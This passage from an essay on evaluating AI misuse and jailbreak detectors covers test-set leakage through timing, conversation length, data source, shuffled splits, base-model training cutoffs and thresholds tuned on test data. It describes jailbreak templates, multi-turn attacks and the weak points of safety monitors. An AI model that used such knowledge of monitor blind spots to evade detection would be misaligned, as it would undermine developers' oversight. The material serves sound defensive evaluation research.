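Misuse detectors can pick up earlier suspicions in much the same way. Suppose an older keyword filter flags the payroll conversation at turn 5, and a new detector receives earlier flags as an input. At turn 6, the new detector can legitimately use that flag. But if the filter led to the discovery of most of the confirmed misuse in the test set, the new detector can score well by repeating the filter's flags. Detectors that judge whole accounts are the most exposed to this problem, because past warnings and restrictions are natural inputs for them.

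User reports have a similar problem because they often arrive after the harm. An employee can report the false payroll notice only after receiving it. If the data file attaches this report to the account without a time, the test can give the detector information at turn 5 that the employee discovered days later. These errors are plausible in AI traffic because researchers have measured similar ones in the hospital data, but the hospital figures don't indicate how large the effect would be.

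There is some direct evidence that refusals can leak the label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one widely used training set for safety detectors, all 10,651 refusals to harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful", so a refusal almost gives away the label to a detector that judges replies. For a detector that judges prompts, a refusal would instead point to the label "harmful", because it is a sign that the model's own safety training has already classed the request as harmful. The test for such a detector therefore shouldn't include the model's reply.

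Hu and colleagues leave out the final reply but keep earlier refusals in the input. This is right, because a live detector would have received those refusals too. But it makes the result depend on the model that produced them. If the developer later deploys a model that refuses less often, the detector loses some of its evidence, and a test on old conversations won't show this.

Language models used as monitors can also be influenced by the ending when they receive the whole record. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared language models that received complete patient records with models that received them step by step, and labelled the faults in their decisions. Claims that the evidence didn't support at the time of the decision made up 1,622 of 5,700 faults (28%) with complete records and 627 of 4,321 (15%) with step-by-step records. The final diagnoses were acceptable in 77.4%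 of cases under both conditions, so a tester who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the difference. The study is about medical decisions, but a developer who asks a language model at which turn an eight-turn conversation became dangerous should expect the same fault if the prompt contains the whole conversation.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

The choice of cases can leak the outcome into the test data even if every field in the records is clean. Researchers who study a rare event often run a case-control study. They start with people the event happened to, look at their records from shortly before, and compare them with people it didn't happen to. This design is inexpensive and uses every rare case, but it gives a misleading picture of how well a model would predict the event in advance.

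Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, demonstrated this by predicting childbirth from insurance claims. They chose childbirth because its course is well known: claims contain useful signs during pregnancy and very few before it. They took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and matched them by age and postal area with 30,000 women who didn't give birth that year. They then set up three studies:

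- Case-control training and testing. The model received one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women.
- Case-control training with a realistic test. The same model received claims from January and had to predict who would give birth that year.
- Realistic training and testing. The model learned from January claims and received January claims in the test.

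Performance was best in the first study and collapsed in the second. In the third it was in between, about as good as predictions from January claims could be. The collapse came largely from women who gave birth late in the year, since a woman who gave birth in November was usually not pregnant in January, or only just. The model had been trained on women about six months pregnant, so when a woman had no pregnancy-related claims, it wrongly gave her a very low probability of giving birth. A neural network did better than logistic regression in the first study and worse in the second, so the more powerful method only fitted the unrealistic task more closely.

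Nobody could run the first test live, because it requires knowing which women are three months from giving birth. The January test is still partly artificial, because Yuan and colleagues chose equal numbers of women with each outcome, which left the base rate far too high. Their experiment isolates the effect of when the prediction is made. A developer who wants to estimate precision also has to correct the base rate.

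Childbirth is an extreme case because its signs appear quite suddenly. Yuan and colleagues also examined a more gradual case, a reported link between a blood protein and heart attacks that was based on blood samples taken at the time of the attack. They simulated sampling the patients at random earlier moments instead. If the protein level had changed gradually, the link would have been between 17% and 64% as strong as reported. The range is wide because nobody had measured how the level changed.

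An AI developer would repeat the childbirth mistake by comparing the last ten messages before each ban with ten messages from ordinary conversations. By then the payroll user is asking for a false login page, which is easy to detect. In live traffic, the detector makes many of its decisions about the same user earlier, while the questions are still about bulk mailing. Recall would fall there, but the size of the drop depends on how early misuse begins to differ from ordinary use and can't be estimated from the childbirth figures. Using only confirmed incidents as positives also distorts the test, because they are the cases that existing checks were able to find. Misuse that nobody reviewed needs separate treatment.

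The two groups can also differ because they were collected from different places. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, give the example of patient numbers assigned one source after another, so that low numbers mostly belong to people with the disease. Misuse cases exported from an investigation team's files could differ from ordinary logs in equally trivial ways, such as blacked-out names or a different date format.

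Some medical researchers have partly fixed the timing problem. *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019) warns that comparing the hours before sepsis with the last hours before a healthy patient's discharge makes the task much easier. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) therefore gives each patient without sepsis a roughly random reference time during the stay. *Explainable machine learning model for in-hospital hypoglycemia risk*, a study of dangerously low blood sugar, still uses this method. It takes the last normal reading before the first low one for patients who had an episode, and a random normal reading for the others. This makes the comparison group more realistic, but the researchers still choose the moment for each case by working backwards from the event.

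### Length as a giveaway

Lasko and colleagues describe another common error, in which researchers use the record from admission to onset for patients who develop sepsis, but the whole stay for those who don't. The time since admission then indicates the label, and so do events that typically happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. The difference in record length can be large. In the data for *MGP-AttTCN* (2019), a sepsis prediction model, the median onset was only 3.4 hours after admission. Its developers matched each patient without sepsis to one with sepsis and cut the two records to the same length.

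The total duration of a stay or treatment also gets into the data as an ordinary input. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias in their inputs, mainly because of temporal leakage. Seven final models used the total time the catheter stayed in place, which nobody knows when it is inserted. In one study this was 21 days for infected patients and 7 for the others. Researchers sometimes catch the mistake themselves. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the same model, which used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death, had also received the total length of stay. The paper's new results replace all the earlier ones.

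In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured this effect directly in AI misuse data. They generated 7,525 conversations in which one language model tried to lead another, step by step, into giving harmful help. An attack ended as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns. Simple classifiers given numerical descriptions of how each conversation moved between topics separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.991.

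Nearly all of this came from conversation length. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made almost no difference, because another input, the total distance the conversation had moved, grows with every turn and so still indicated length. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns of the same conversations, it was 0.61.

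These classifiers distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, so the figures don't show how well anyone could separate misuse from benign use. The correction also changes which attacks are in the test. Going by the reported percentages, about 640 of some 5,200 successful attacks remained, along with nearly all the failures, because most successes had ended before turn 6. The 0.61 therefore describes conversations that reached turn 6, which nobody can identify when a detector is working at turn 2. Ozmen and Majumdar's advice to publish results with and without equal lengths is sound, because the gap shows how much of the performance can be explained by length.

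Length is a confound in other AI detection tasks too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often predicted false statements just as well as much more elaborate detectors did.

In live traffic, the link between conversation length and misuse probably depends on how the developer enforces its rules. If the system closes a conversation at the first alarm, recorded misuse will be short. If it only refuses, persistent users will rephrase their requests and recorded misuse will be long. A detector that has learned either pattern may fail when the developer changes the policy. This too is an inference, but a tester can check it easily by training a model on the number of turns alone. If that model's AUROC is well above 0.5, the detector's result needs a closer look.

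### Using storage times and fixed moments

The repair for late entries is to use the time at which the system stored each field. Ramadan and colleagues recommend this for hospital records, because other timestamps can mislead. Their example is a flag that marks a condition as present on admission. It sounds like early information, but staff assign it after the diagnostic codes, which they finalise after discharge. An invented set of fields for the payroll conversation shows how the rule would work for a decision at turn 5:

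| Field | What it describes | When the system stored it | Usable at turn 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the account | An earlier conversation | The previous month | Yes |
| User's message | Turn 5 | Turn 5 | Yes |
| Flag from a nightly filter | Turn 2 | The following night | No |
| Report from an employee | The message from turn 7 | Day 3 | No |
| Reviewer's category | The whole conversation | Day 30 | No |

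The nightly flag is the easiest to get wrong because it describes something that happened before turn 5. Storage times work only if the system also keeps old values. The database Ramadan and colleagues used contains the final diagnostic codes but no history of changes, so nobody can reconstruct what a doctor would have found there on day 2. A developer that overwrites "active" with "banned" has the same problem and would need to save each change as a new entry. Ramadan and colleagues also want every study to fix the moment of prediction in advance and to state where each type of input came from and when it was available.

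A tester can avoid choosing moments by outcome by fixing them before looking at the labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest using a common starting date, as in their January test, or dividing each person's history into days or weeks and sampling from all of it. A third option is to go back a random length of time from each event, but this covers the event's whole development only if the longest interval reaches back to the start of that development. For a misuse detector, the simplest equivalent is to score every message in a random sample of traffic, or every account on the first day of each month. Misuse is rare, so a tester may have to include extra misuse cases and then weight the results to match the true base rate.

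Length needs one more rule. If T is the number of turns a conversation eventually had, the fair comparison for a decision at turn k is among all conversations with

T ≥ k,

using only their first k turns. Whether a conversation has reached turn k is known at turn k, so this condition doesn't use the future. Requiring T ≥ 6 for a decision at turn 2 does.

These steps all leave in flags and refusals that came before the decision, which may well help a live detector. To find out what the detector adds, a tester can follow Kamran and colleagues and count only alarms that came before the first flag, user report or review. Running a simple model without those inputs at the same cutoffs then gives an idea of how much of any drop comes from having less of the conversation to work with.

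## What does shuffling the data by date conceal?

Even when every test record stops at the right moment, the detector may have learned from traffic that came later. This happens in a shuffled split, where the tester assigns conversations to the training and test data at random, whatever their dates. In cross-validation, a common variant, the tester divides the data at random into, say, ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Both methods are sound if the traffic stays the same over time, but misuse changes because people copy methods that work and drop those that developers have learned to block.

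### Copies of one campaign

Suppose the group behind the payroll conversation opened 40 such conversations between March and May, each with the same sequence of questions and a different company name. A tester then picks 20% of all conversations at random for the test set. If one of the 40 lands there, the probability that the training data contain at least one other copy is

1 − q^(k − 1),

where q is the share of conversations that go to the test set and k is the number of copies. With two copies this is 80%, with five it is 99.8%, and with 40 it is practically certain. The campaign's first conversation is the clearest case, since all the other copies came later. A live detector would have had no copy to learn from.

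Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the 40 conversations differ in their details. In *Time-Robust Evaluation for Multi-Dataset Intrusion Detection Reveals Temporal Shortcuts and Strong Baselines*, McCleary (2026) checked data on network attacks for overlap between the training and test sets. No record identifier appeared in both, but broader groups of related records did, and McCleary warns that separate identifiers don't guarantee separate content.

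A time-ordered split, in which all training data precede all test data, keeps later copies of a test conversation out of the training data. If a campaign runs across the dividing date, its early conversations will be in the training data and its late ones in the test data. This isn't leakage, because a live detector could also have trained on the earlier copies. But the recall figure then mixes familiar campaigns with new ones, so the tester should report recall separately for campaigns that began after the training data end. Investigators may need months to work out which conversations belong to the same campaign, but testers can still use that knowledge to sort the cases, as long as the detector has no access to it.

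### TESSERACT's three constraints

Malware researchers met this problem before AI developers did. Malicious programs come in families of close variants, and a detector that has trained on one variant can often recognise the others. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three constraints for a realistic test:

- All training programs are older than all test programs. In symbols, time(i) < time(j) for every program i in the training data and every program j in the test data.
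- In each slot of the test period, such as a month, the malicious and harmless programs come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test data is close to its share in real use.

Other researchers had already proposed the first constraint, and Pendlebury and colleagues added the other two. The second matters because Android keeps gaining new functions. If the harmless apps in a dataset are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can separate them by looking for recent functions, without learning anything about malware.

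Pendlebury and colleagues applied the constraints to two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In the time-ordered test, the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and classified those from 2015 and 2016. The table shows F1 with 10% malware in both the training and the test data.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled (ten-part cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
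| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Time-ordered | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both detectors recognised older malware better than newer malware. This is consistent with later variants helping detectors recognise earlier ones, and it suggests that distance in time alone doesn't explain the drop in performance.

Not all of the drop from 0.91 to 0.58 comes from removing future knowledge. In cross-validation the detector trained on nine tenths of three years of apps, but in the time-ordered test it trained on one year and then went two years without an update. The 0.58 is the right figure for a detector that nobody updates. For a team that retrains every month, a better test would train the detector on everything up to a given month, have it classify the next month's apps, and repeat this for each later month.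 That test would probably show a smaller drop.

The third constraint matters as much as the first. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware to 90% in both the training and the test data, F1 in the time-ordered test rose to 0.94 for DREBIN and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. A program that flags every app would get an F1 of 0.95 on such data, so these scores don't show that the detectors had stopped ageing. A tester who orders the data correctly but uses the wrong class balance can still fail to notice that a detector has become nearly useless.

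To compare detectors that age at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

where f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. So does one that scores 0.7 every month, which is a reason to publish the monthly scores as well.

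The ranking of the detectors also changed. MaMaDroid had the best published result, an F1 of up to 0.99, on data that were 86% malware. With 10% malware and shuffled dates, DREBIN was about level with a neural network that used the same inputs. In the time-ordered test, the neural network came first, with an AUT of 0.64, although DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. A team that retrains often might therefore prefer DREBIN, and one that rarely retrains should prefer the neural network, but the shuffled results don't show this difference.

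A shuffled split hides more when the threat changes faster. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from five years and again found that performance could fall by up to half. They also tested malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where the change over time was less pronounced. Applying the Android figures to AI misuse would require first measuring how fast misuse changes.

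### How common the error is

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences and found "data snooping" at least partly present in 73% of them. Data snooping means training a model with data that wouldn't be available in practice. Researchers may use the test data before the final evaluation (for example, by fitting word weights on the whole dataset), ignore dates, or clean the data using information that nobody would have in practice. The 73% covers all three practices, so the share of papers with shuffled dates would be lower.

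The same review, by Arp and colleagues, gives a reason to think even the time-ordered results in *TESSERACT* are a little too good. Its examples of improper data cleaning include dropping apps that too few virus scanners detect. To get reliable labels, *TESSERACT* left out apps that only one to three scanners had flagged, about 13% of the collection it drew from, but a live detector has to classify those doubtful apps too.

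Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated the exercise for 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. They judged that leakage was present or likely in 47 of them (65%), and only ten of those 47 discussed it. They rated 27 of the 47 as "likely", meaning they had no direct evidence of leakage but had reason to suspect it, for instance because the test data were already public when the developer collected the model's training data. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers seldom rule leakage out, but weaker evidence of how many results are wrong.

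### JailbreaksOverTime

Few datasets of AI misuse include dates, so for several years nobody could run a test like *TESSERACT*'s on AI safeguards. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They focused on universal jailbreaks, templates that a user can combine with any harmful request.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 templates and their vote counts from archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-rising vote counts, and added a different harmful request to each. The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places. They relabelled this collection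 because many of its labels were unsuitable. The benign prompts come from WildChat and cover the same months, as *TESSERACT*'s second constraint requires.

Piet and colleagues built their detector by further training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. They trained one version on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. They retrained two others every week on all the data so far, one using human labels and the other using labels the previous week's detector had assigned.

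| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The fixed detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, a clear case of drift. Piet and colleagues didn't run a shuffled test, but the detector with weekly human labels suggests what one would show, because its training data soon include most of the templates. Recall in a shuffled test would probably be at least 99.7%. A developer who relied on that figure and left the detector unchanged would expect to miss about 3 jailbreaks in 1,000 but would be missing 55 by the end of the year.

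Retraining on the detector's own labels worked because these jailbreaks changed slowly, but it had limits. When the first human-labelled period was a week instead of a month, recall at a false positive rate of 0.3% was 97.3%, compared with 99.8% with human labels throughout. The retrained detector also did poorly on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG. The nine-month decline therefore reflects gradual change among templates written by people, and a new technique could cause a much larger and more sudden drop.

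### Auditing JailbreaksOverTime

The study's training data predates its test data, which puts it ahead of most work on jailbreak detectors. However, some of its other choices still let later knowledge into the evaluation or make the task easier.

The dates Piet and colleagues use depend partly on hindsight. They treat a JailbreakChat template as new on its "peak day", the day it received the most net votes, and ignore everything before that. Nobody can identify a peak until the votes have fallen off. The detector never receives the votes, so this isn't leakage through its inputs, but it changes which templates count as new. A template that was posted in March and peaked in June is absent from the first month's training data, although a team working in March could have collected it. This makes the fixed detector look worse than it should and exaggerates the drift. The effect on the retrained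 detectors is unclear, because they lose the chance to learn from early copies but may have trained on imitations by the peak day. Piet and colleagues also removed 18 JailbreakHub prompts whose dates conflicted with the peak day of a matching template, so at least some templates were probably in use before their official date. Repeating the test with the date of each template's first appearance would show how much this matters.

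The shared templates are a bigger concern. Two of the 76 were never drawn, so the 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts are copies of 74 templates, about 40 copies each. The harmful request differs every time, but it is only a sentence, while the template is often several paragraphs long. Once a template has entered the training data, its later copies are easy to detect. Recall on all prompts is therefore higher than recall on new templates would be, especially for the retrained detectors. People do paste popular jailbreaks, so the overall figure may be a fair estimate of the share of attempts a live detector would catch, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles new jailbreaks.

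Copies also make the results less certain than they would be with 3,900 independent cases. At most 3,600 jailbreaks remain after the first month, so the fixed detector's overall miss rate of 4.2% is about 150 prompts, and four templates with an average number of copies could account for all of them. The last month has about 300 JailbreakChat prompts, and 5.5% of those is 16 or 17, which a single popular template might explain. Piet and colleagues give a margin of two percentage points for the fixed detector's recall, but they calculated it by retraining with different random seeds, which doesn't measure how the result would change with other templates.

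The same arithmetic gives some support to the retrained detectors. A recall of 99.7% leaves about 11 misses. If the detectors had missed each new template until the following week's retraining, there would have been many more misses, unless hardly any new templates arrived. They must have detected most new templates before being retrained on them, presumably because they resembled earlier ones.

The choice of threshold probably also inflated the results. Piet and colleagues report recall at exactly 0.1% false positives and describe no separate calibration set, so they may have chosen the threshold using the test scores. This would favour all three detectors, because a team running a detector live has to fix its threshold in advance. The threshold also depends on very few cases, since 0.1% of the benign prompts is fewer than 20.

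Finally, all the benign prompts come from WildChat, while all but 54 of the jailbreaks come from the other two collections. The harmful requests come from yet more datasets. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the style of each collection, which would raise recall for every version.

### Leakage by source

Arp and colleagues measured this effect in Android malware. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. The recall of the detector DREBIN fell from 96% to 85%, and a second detector's fell from 88% to 73%. DREBIN had partly learned to tell the stores apart, since one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was a link to Google Play. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a tester who reported accuracy alone would hardly have noticed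 the problem.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied the same fault in detectors of malicious prompts. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and instructions hidden in e-mails or web content. Fomin merged two of the datasets, both made up of attempts to get a password out of a model. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a detector can often label a prompt correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A simple classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts.

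Fomin trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Under ordinary cross-validation, its AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then tested the probe on each dataset after training it on all the others, and the AUROC for the combined scores was 0.912. The AUROC also fell for three other language models, by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. The official test sets that come with some of the datasets did not reveal the problem, because their prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. The probe's AUROC on those test sets was 0.997.

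The size of the drop varied widely between datasets. On one with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on another mixed dataset it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the first. Because the drop varies this much, a developer can't reliably estimate accuracy on live traffic by subtracting eight points from a cross-validated result.

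The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 reflects more than leakage. Holding out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack. The merged password dataset is the only one devoted to its kind of attack, so when Fomin held it out, the probe lost most of its examples of that attack as well as its clues about the source. Combining scores from separately trained probes may lower the AUROC further, because a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Duplicates, however, make the 0.912 slightly too high. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all benign, had exact copies in other datasets, so some held-out benign prompts still had copies in the training data.

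Leakage by source and leakage by date need separate remedies. Fomin's method ignores dates, so when it holds out InjecAgent, a dataset from 2024, the training data still include LLMail, from a 2025 competition. Fomin acknowledges that the method can miss failures caused by drift in live traffic. Ordering by date does not prevent leakage by source, as JailbreaksOverTime illustrates.

The two faults can also combine. McCleary pooled seven public datasets of network traffic, split them at random and found that absolute time strongly predicted the correct label. The datasets had different recording schedules, so the time indicated which dataset a record came from. When McCleary hid the absolute time, the average F1 across classes fell by between 0.31 and 0.48, and the ranking of the models changed. A misuse detector that receives the date of each message could learn a similar shortcut under a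 shuffled split, because the date might place a conversation within a known campaign.

### Base models trained after the test period

A time-ordered split controls only the data the tester trains the detector on. It does not prevent parametric leakage, in which the weights of the underlying language model already contain information from after the split date.

In JailbreaksOverTime, the "fixed" detector was trained on only one month of labelled examples, but its base model, Llama 3.2, could have been trained on jailbreak templates from the following nine months. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, and the model card gives December 2023 as the pretraining cutoff, which is after nearly the whole test period. The templates were on a public website, and people discussed and copied them on Reddit. Meta's safety training, which took place after the jailbreaks had become well known, may also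 have helped the detector.

This would make recall look too high and the drift too small, the opposite of the bias from peak-day dating. A detector built on a language model from early 2023 might have declined faster. But it could also have been worse from the start, because older models of that size were weaker. A fair comparison would need base models of similar ability with different cutoffs. Piet and colleagues didn't make that comparison, and the size of the effect is unknown.

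Work on forecasting shows that later knowledge in the weights does affect answers. Researchers often test a language model's forecasts on past events, telling it to pretend that it is still the day before. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried this on 350 cases, in which models had to predict US Supreme Court rulings, basketball salaries and the ranking of stock returns. They split each model's reasoning into single factual claims. For a claim c, they define τ(c) as the earliest time at which c was publicly known or could be worked out from public knowledge. The claim is a leak if

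τ(c) > t,

where t is the date on which the model is supposed to be making its forecast. They then estimated how much each claim had contributed to the prediction.

Leakage was substantial with standard prompts, even when they told the model to respect the date. Searching only for documents from before that date didn't solve the problem, because the model could still draw on its memory. Zhang and colleagues' system checks every claim against dated sources and has the model write a new answer if any claim fails. This reduced leakage by 75% to 99%.

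A developer who tests a language model as a misuse monitor on old conversations should therefore not expect an instruction such as "judge this as of April 2023" to work. If the monitor explains its verdicts, the developer can check the claims in its explanations, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A classifier or probe that only produces a score, such as the detector in JailbreaksOverTime, makes no claims to check.

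Evertz and colleagues trained a small model to find security flaws in code and deliberately added part of the test set to its training data. With 20% of the test set included, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost linearly as they added more. Leakage through pretraining would probably have a smaller effect, because their leaked examples came with the correct labels and the model trained on them ten times. A base model trains on a jailbreak from a forum post once or a few times, perhaps with a comment that it works.

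They also looked for signs that seven existing language models had memorised one of the public datasets of code flaws. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 pieces of code, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This is reassuring for that dataset, but a model can learn what a type of attack looks like without being able to reproduce an example. JailbreakChat's templates may also be easier to memorise, because people reposted them so often. Running the same check on Llama 3.2 would take little effort. If the model could complete templates from late 2023, that would prove a leak, but a failure wouldn't rule one out.

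Evertz and colleagues mainly advise using test data from after the model's training cutoff. For a misuse detector, the base model's cutoff should come first, followed by the end of the detector's own training data, the choice of threshold, and the start of the test. If some of the test data are older than the cutoff, the tester can compare performance before and after it. A drop after the cutoff may mean that the model had memorized older cases, but newer attacks could also be harder, so the comparison is most useful when performance was stable until the cutoff.

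Developers who test a new detector on their own recent traffic can meet this requirement fairly easily. It is harder for academics, who depend on public datasets that age as new base models are released. JailbreaksOverTime is already unsuitable for a strict test of any detector built on a language model from 2024 or later, even though its dates are in order.

### When a shuffled split is defensible

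Shuffling is a reasonable way to measure how well a detector can separate misuse from benign use if nothing changes. Pendlebury and colleagues accept it for this purpose, provided that both classes still come from the same period and the share of malware is realistic. For misuse detectors, the tester should also keep all examples from the same campaign or template on one side of the split. The report should state that the result only measures performance if nothing changes, since most readers will assume it covers more.

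Testing a detector on both a shuffled and a time-ordered split of the same data can be more informative than using either alone, because the gap between the results indicates how much performance drops as time passes. For a fair comparison, the detector should train on the same number of cases each time. If the gap is small, as it might be where threats change slowly, the shuffled result is a good approximation and makes fuller use of scarce misuse cases, but the tester has to run the time-ordered test to find this out.

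Some data have no meaningful dates. If a company's testers write 2,000 attack prompts in one week, sorting them by time achieves nothing. A random split by template or author is better, though it can't show how well the detector will work over time.

Training on later data is legitimate when the task is to search past records. A developer that has just learned of a new phishing method, for example, may want to search last year's logs for accounts that used it. The developer is making the decision now and can use this month's examples, so a test that trains on new cases and looks for old ones matches the task. DREBIN's 0.76 on older apps is the kind of figure that would be relevant to such a search, while its 0.58 on newer apps is the kind that would be relevant to a detector left in live service.

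## What happens when the alarm threshold is chosen on the traffic being tested?

A time-ordered split keeps later traffic out of the training data, but a tester can still use the test traffic to choose the threshold, τ. The tester already has all the test scores and labels and can try every value, whereas a developer has to pick τ before the traffic arrives.

Testers tune a detector on the test data when they use that data to pick the threshold with the best F1, read off recall at a fixed false positive rate, set a separate threshold for each dataset, or select the best-scoring version of the model.

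### The threshold with the best F1

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, measures F1 at a range of thresholds. Two of the classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 near a threshold of 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. The paper reasonably concludes that testing at 0.5 may understate how good such models are. But the peak F1 is the best that any threshold could have achieved on those prompts, and a developer without the labels would have had to find 0.1 some other way.

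*Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives an idea of how much of the gain is available in advance. It tests a detector of alignment failures in AI systems on 31 benchmarks, with the threshold set in four ways:

| Source of the threshold | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.706 |
| Ten labelled items from the benchmark | 0.793 |
| One half of the benchmark, with the test on the other half | 0.822 |
| The test items themselves | 0.849 |

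Most of the improvement over 0.5 is real, since anyone with some labelled examples could have achieved it. The last 0.027 requires already having the labels for the test half. Even 0.822 is probably optimistic for live traffic, because the labelled half comes from the same benchmark as the test half.

The best threshold for F1 also depends on how common the failures are. In one benchmark, which tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 82% of the items are failures. The fitted threshold reached an F1 of 0.901 there, the same score a detector would get by flagging everything. That threshold would be useless in live traffic, where misuse might be one conversation in 10,000.

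The effect can be much larger in network intrusion detection, where software looks for attackers in a company's traffic. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) examines Pikachu, a detector that sets its threshold using the labels of the traffic it is tested on. Zhao and Hassan instead set the threshold on the first half of the period after training and kept it for the second half. On the LANL dataset, the share of attack campaigns with at least one correct alarm fell from 59.6% to zero. On a second dataset, recall fell by 83.6 percentage points. On a third, recall stayed the same but the false positive rate rose by 34.7 points.

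These drops may not all come from the threshold. On the fourth dataset, precision fell by 54.5 points although recall and the false positive rate hardly moved. This could mean that attacks were rarer in the second half. If so, the other comparisons may also reflect a change in the test traffic.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A result such as "80% recall at 0.1% false positives" can read like a description of a live system even when the tester chose the threshold using the test data. The tester can sort the benign test cases by score and place τ so that 0.1% of them lie above it, as Piet and colleagues may have done with their jailbreak detectors. The tester has then chosen the false positive rate, and there is no evidence that a developer who set τ beforehand would have achieved the same rate.

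The recall figure is still useful for comparing detectors. It measures how well they rank cases at low false positive rates, whereas AUROC also counts performance at rates nobody would accept. It is also the highest recall any threshold within the false positive budget could have reached on that test set, so a low value is more conclusive than a high one. Zhao and Hassan built a deliberately simple detector, GIDS-Lite, and read its recall at a 1% false positive rate off the test curve. Recall was 94% on one dataset and 62%, 9% and zero on the other three. On the dataset where it was zero, no threshold could have made the detector work within that budget.

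GIDS-Lite also had a threshold that Zhao and Hassan had fixed on earlier data. At that threshold, its false positive rate ranged from 0.9% to 58.7% across the four datasets. An operator would have faced these rates, and the recall figures at a 1% false positive rate don't show them.

Reporting both recall and the false positive rate on the test data solves most of the problem. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does this after setting thresholds on training data for target false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At the 10% target, averaging the scores from 15 prompts gave 0.09 points more recall than using one selected prompt, but also 0.86 points more false positives. A reader who saw only the recall would have thought averaging was slightly better.

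### A separate threshold for each dataset

Developers of prompt-attack detectors often test them on many public datasets. If they pick a threshold for each dataset, the results measure how well the detector separates attacks from benign prompts within each one. But live messages aren't labeled by dataset, so the developers can't know which threshold to apply.

Suppose a detector is tested on two datasets. In the first, the benign prompts are customer-service questions that score below 0.2, and the attacks score 0.5. In the second, the benign prompts come from security students and score up to 0.8, and the attacks score 0.9. The detector makes no mistakes if the threshold is 0.2 for the first dataset and 0.8 for the second. When the two kinds of traffic are mixed, a threshold of 0.8 misses every attack from the first dataset, and a threshold of 0.2 flags many of the students' prompts.

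Separate thresholds are legitimate if the system can tell the groups apart at decision time. The hospital is known when the Epic sepsis model scores a patient, so each hospital could use its own threshold if it set that threshold on earlier patients. An AI developer could do the same for different products.

*Gate AI* (2026) is a vendor's report on its own detector, so its results aren't good evidence of how well the product works, but one of its practices is worth copying. The vendor uses a single threshold θ for all datasets, chosen for the best F1 with at most 1% false positives. It then finds, for each source s, the threshold θ(s) that would have given the same false positive rate on that source alone, and reports

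σ = the standard deviation of θ(s) − θ across sources.
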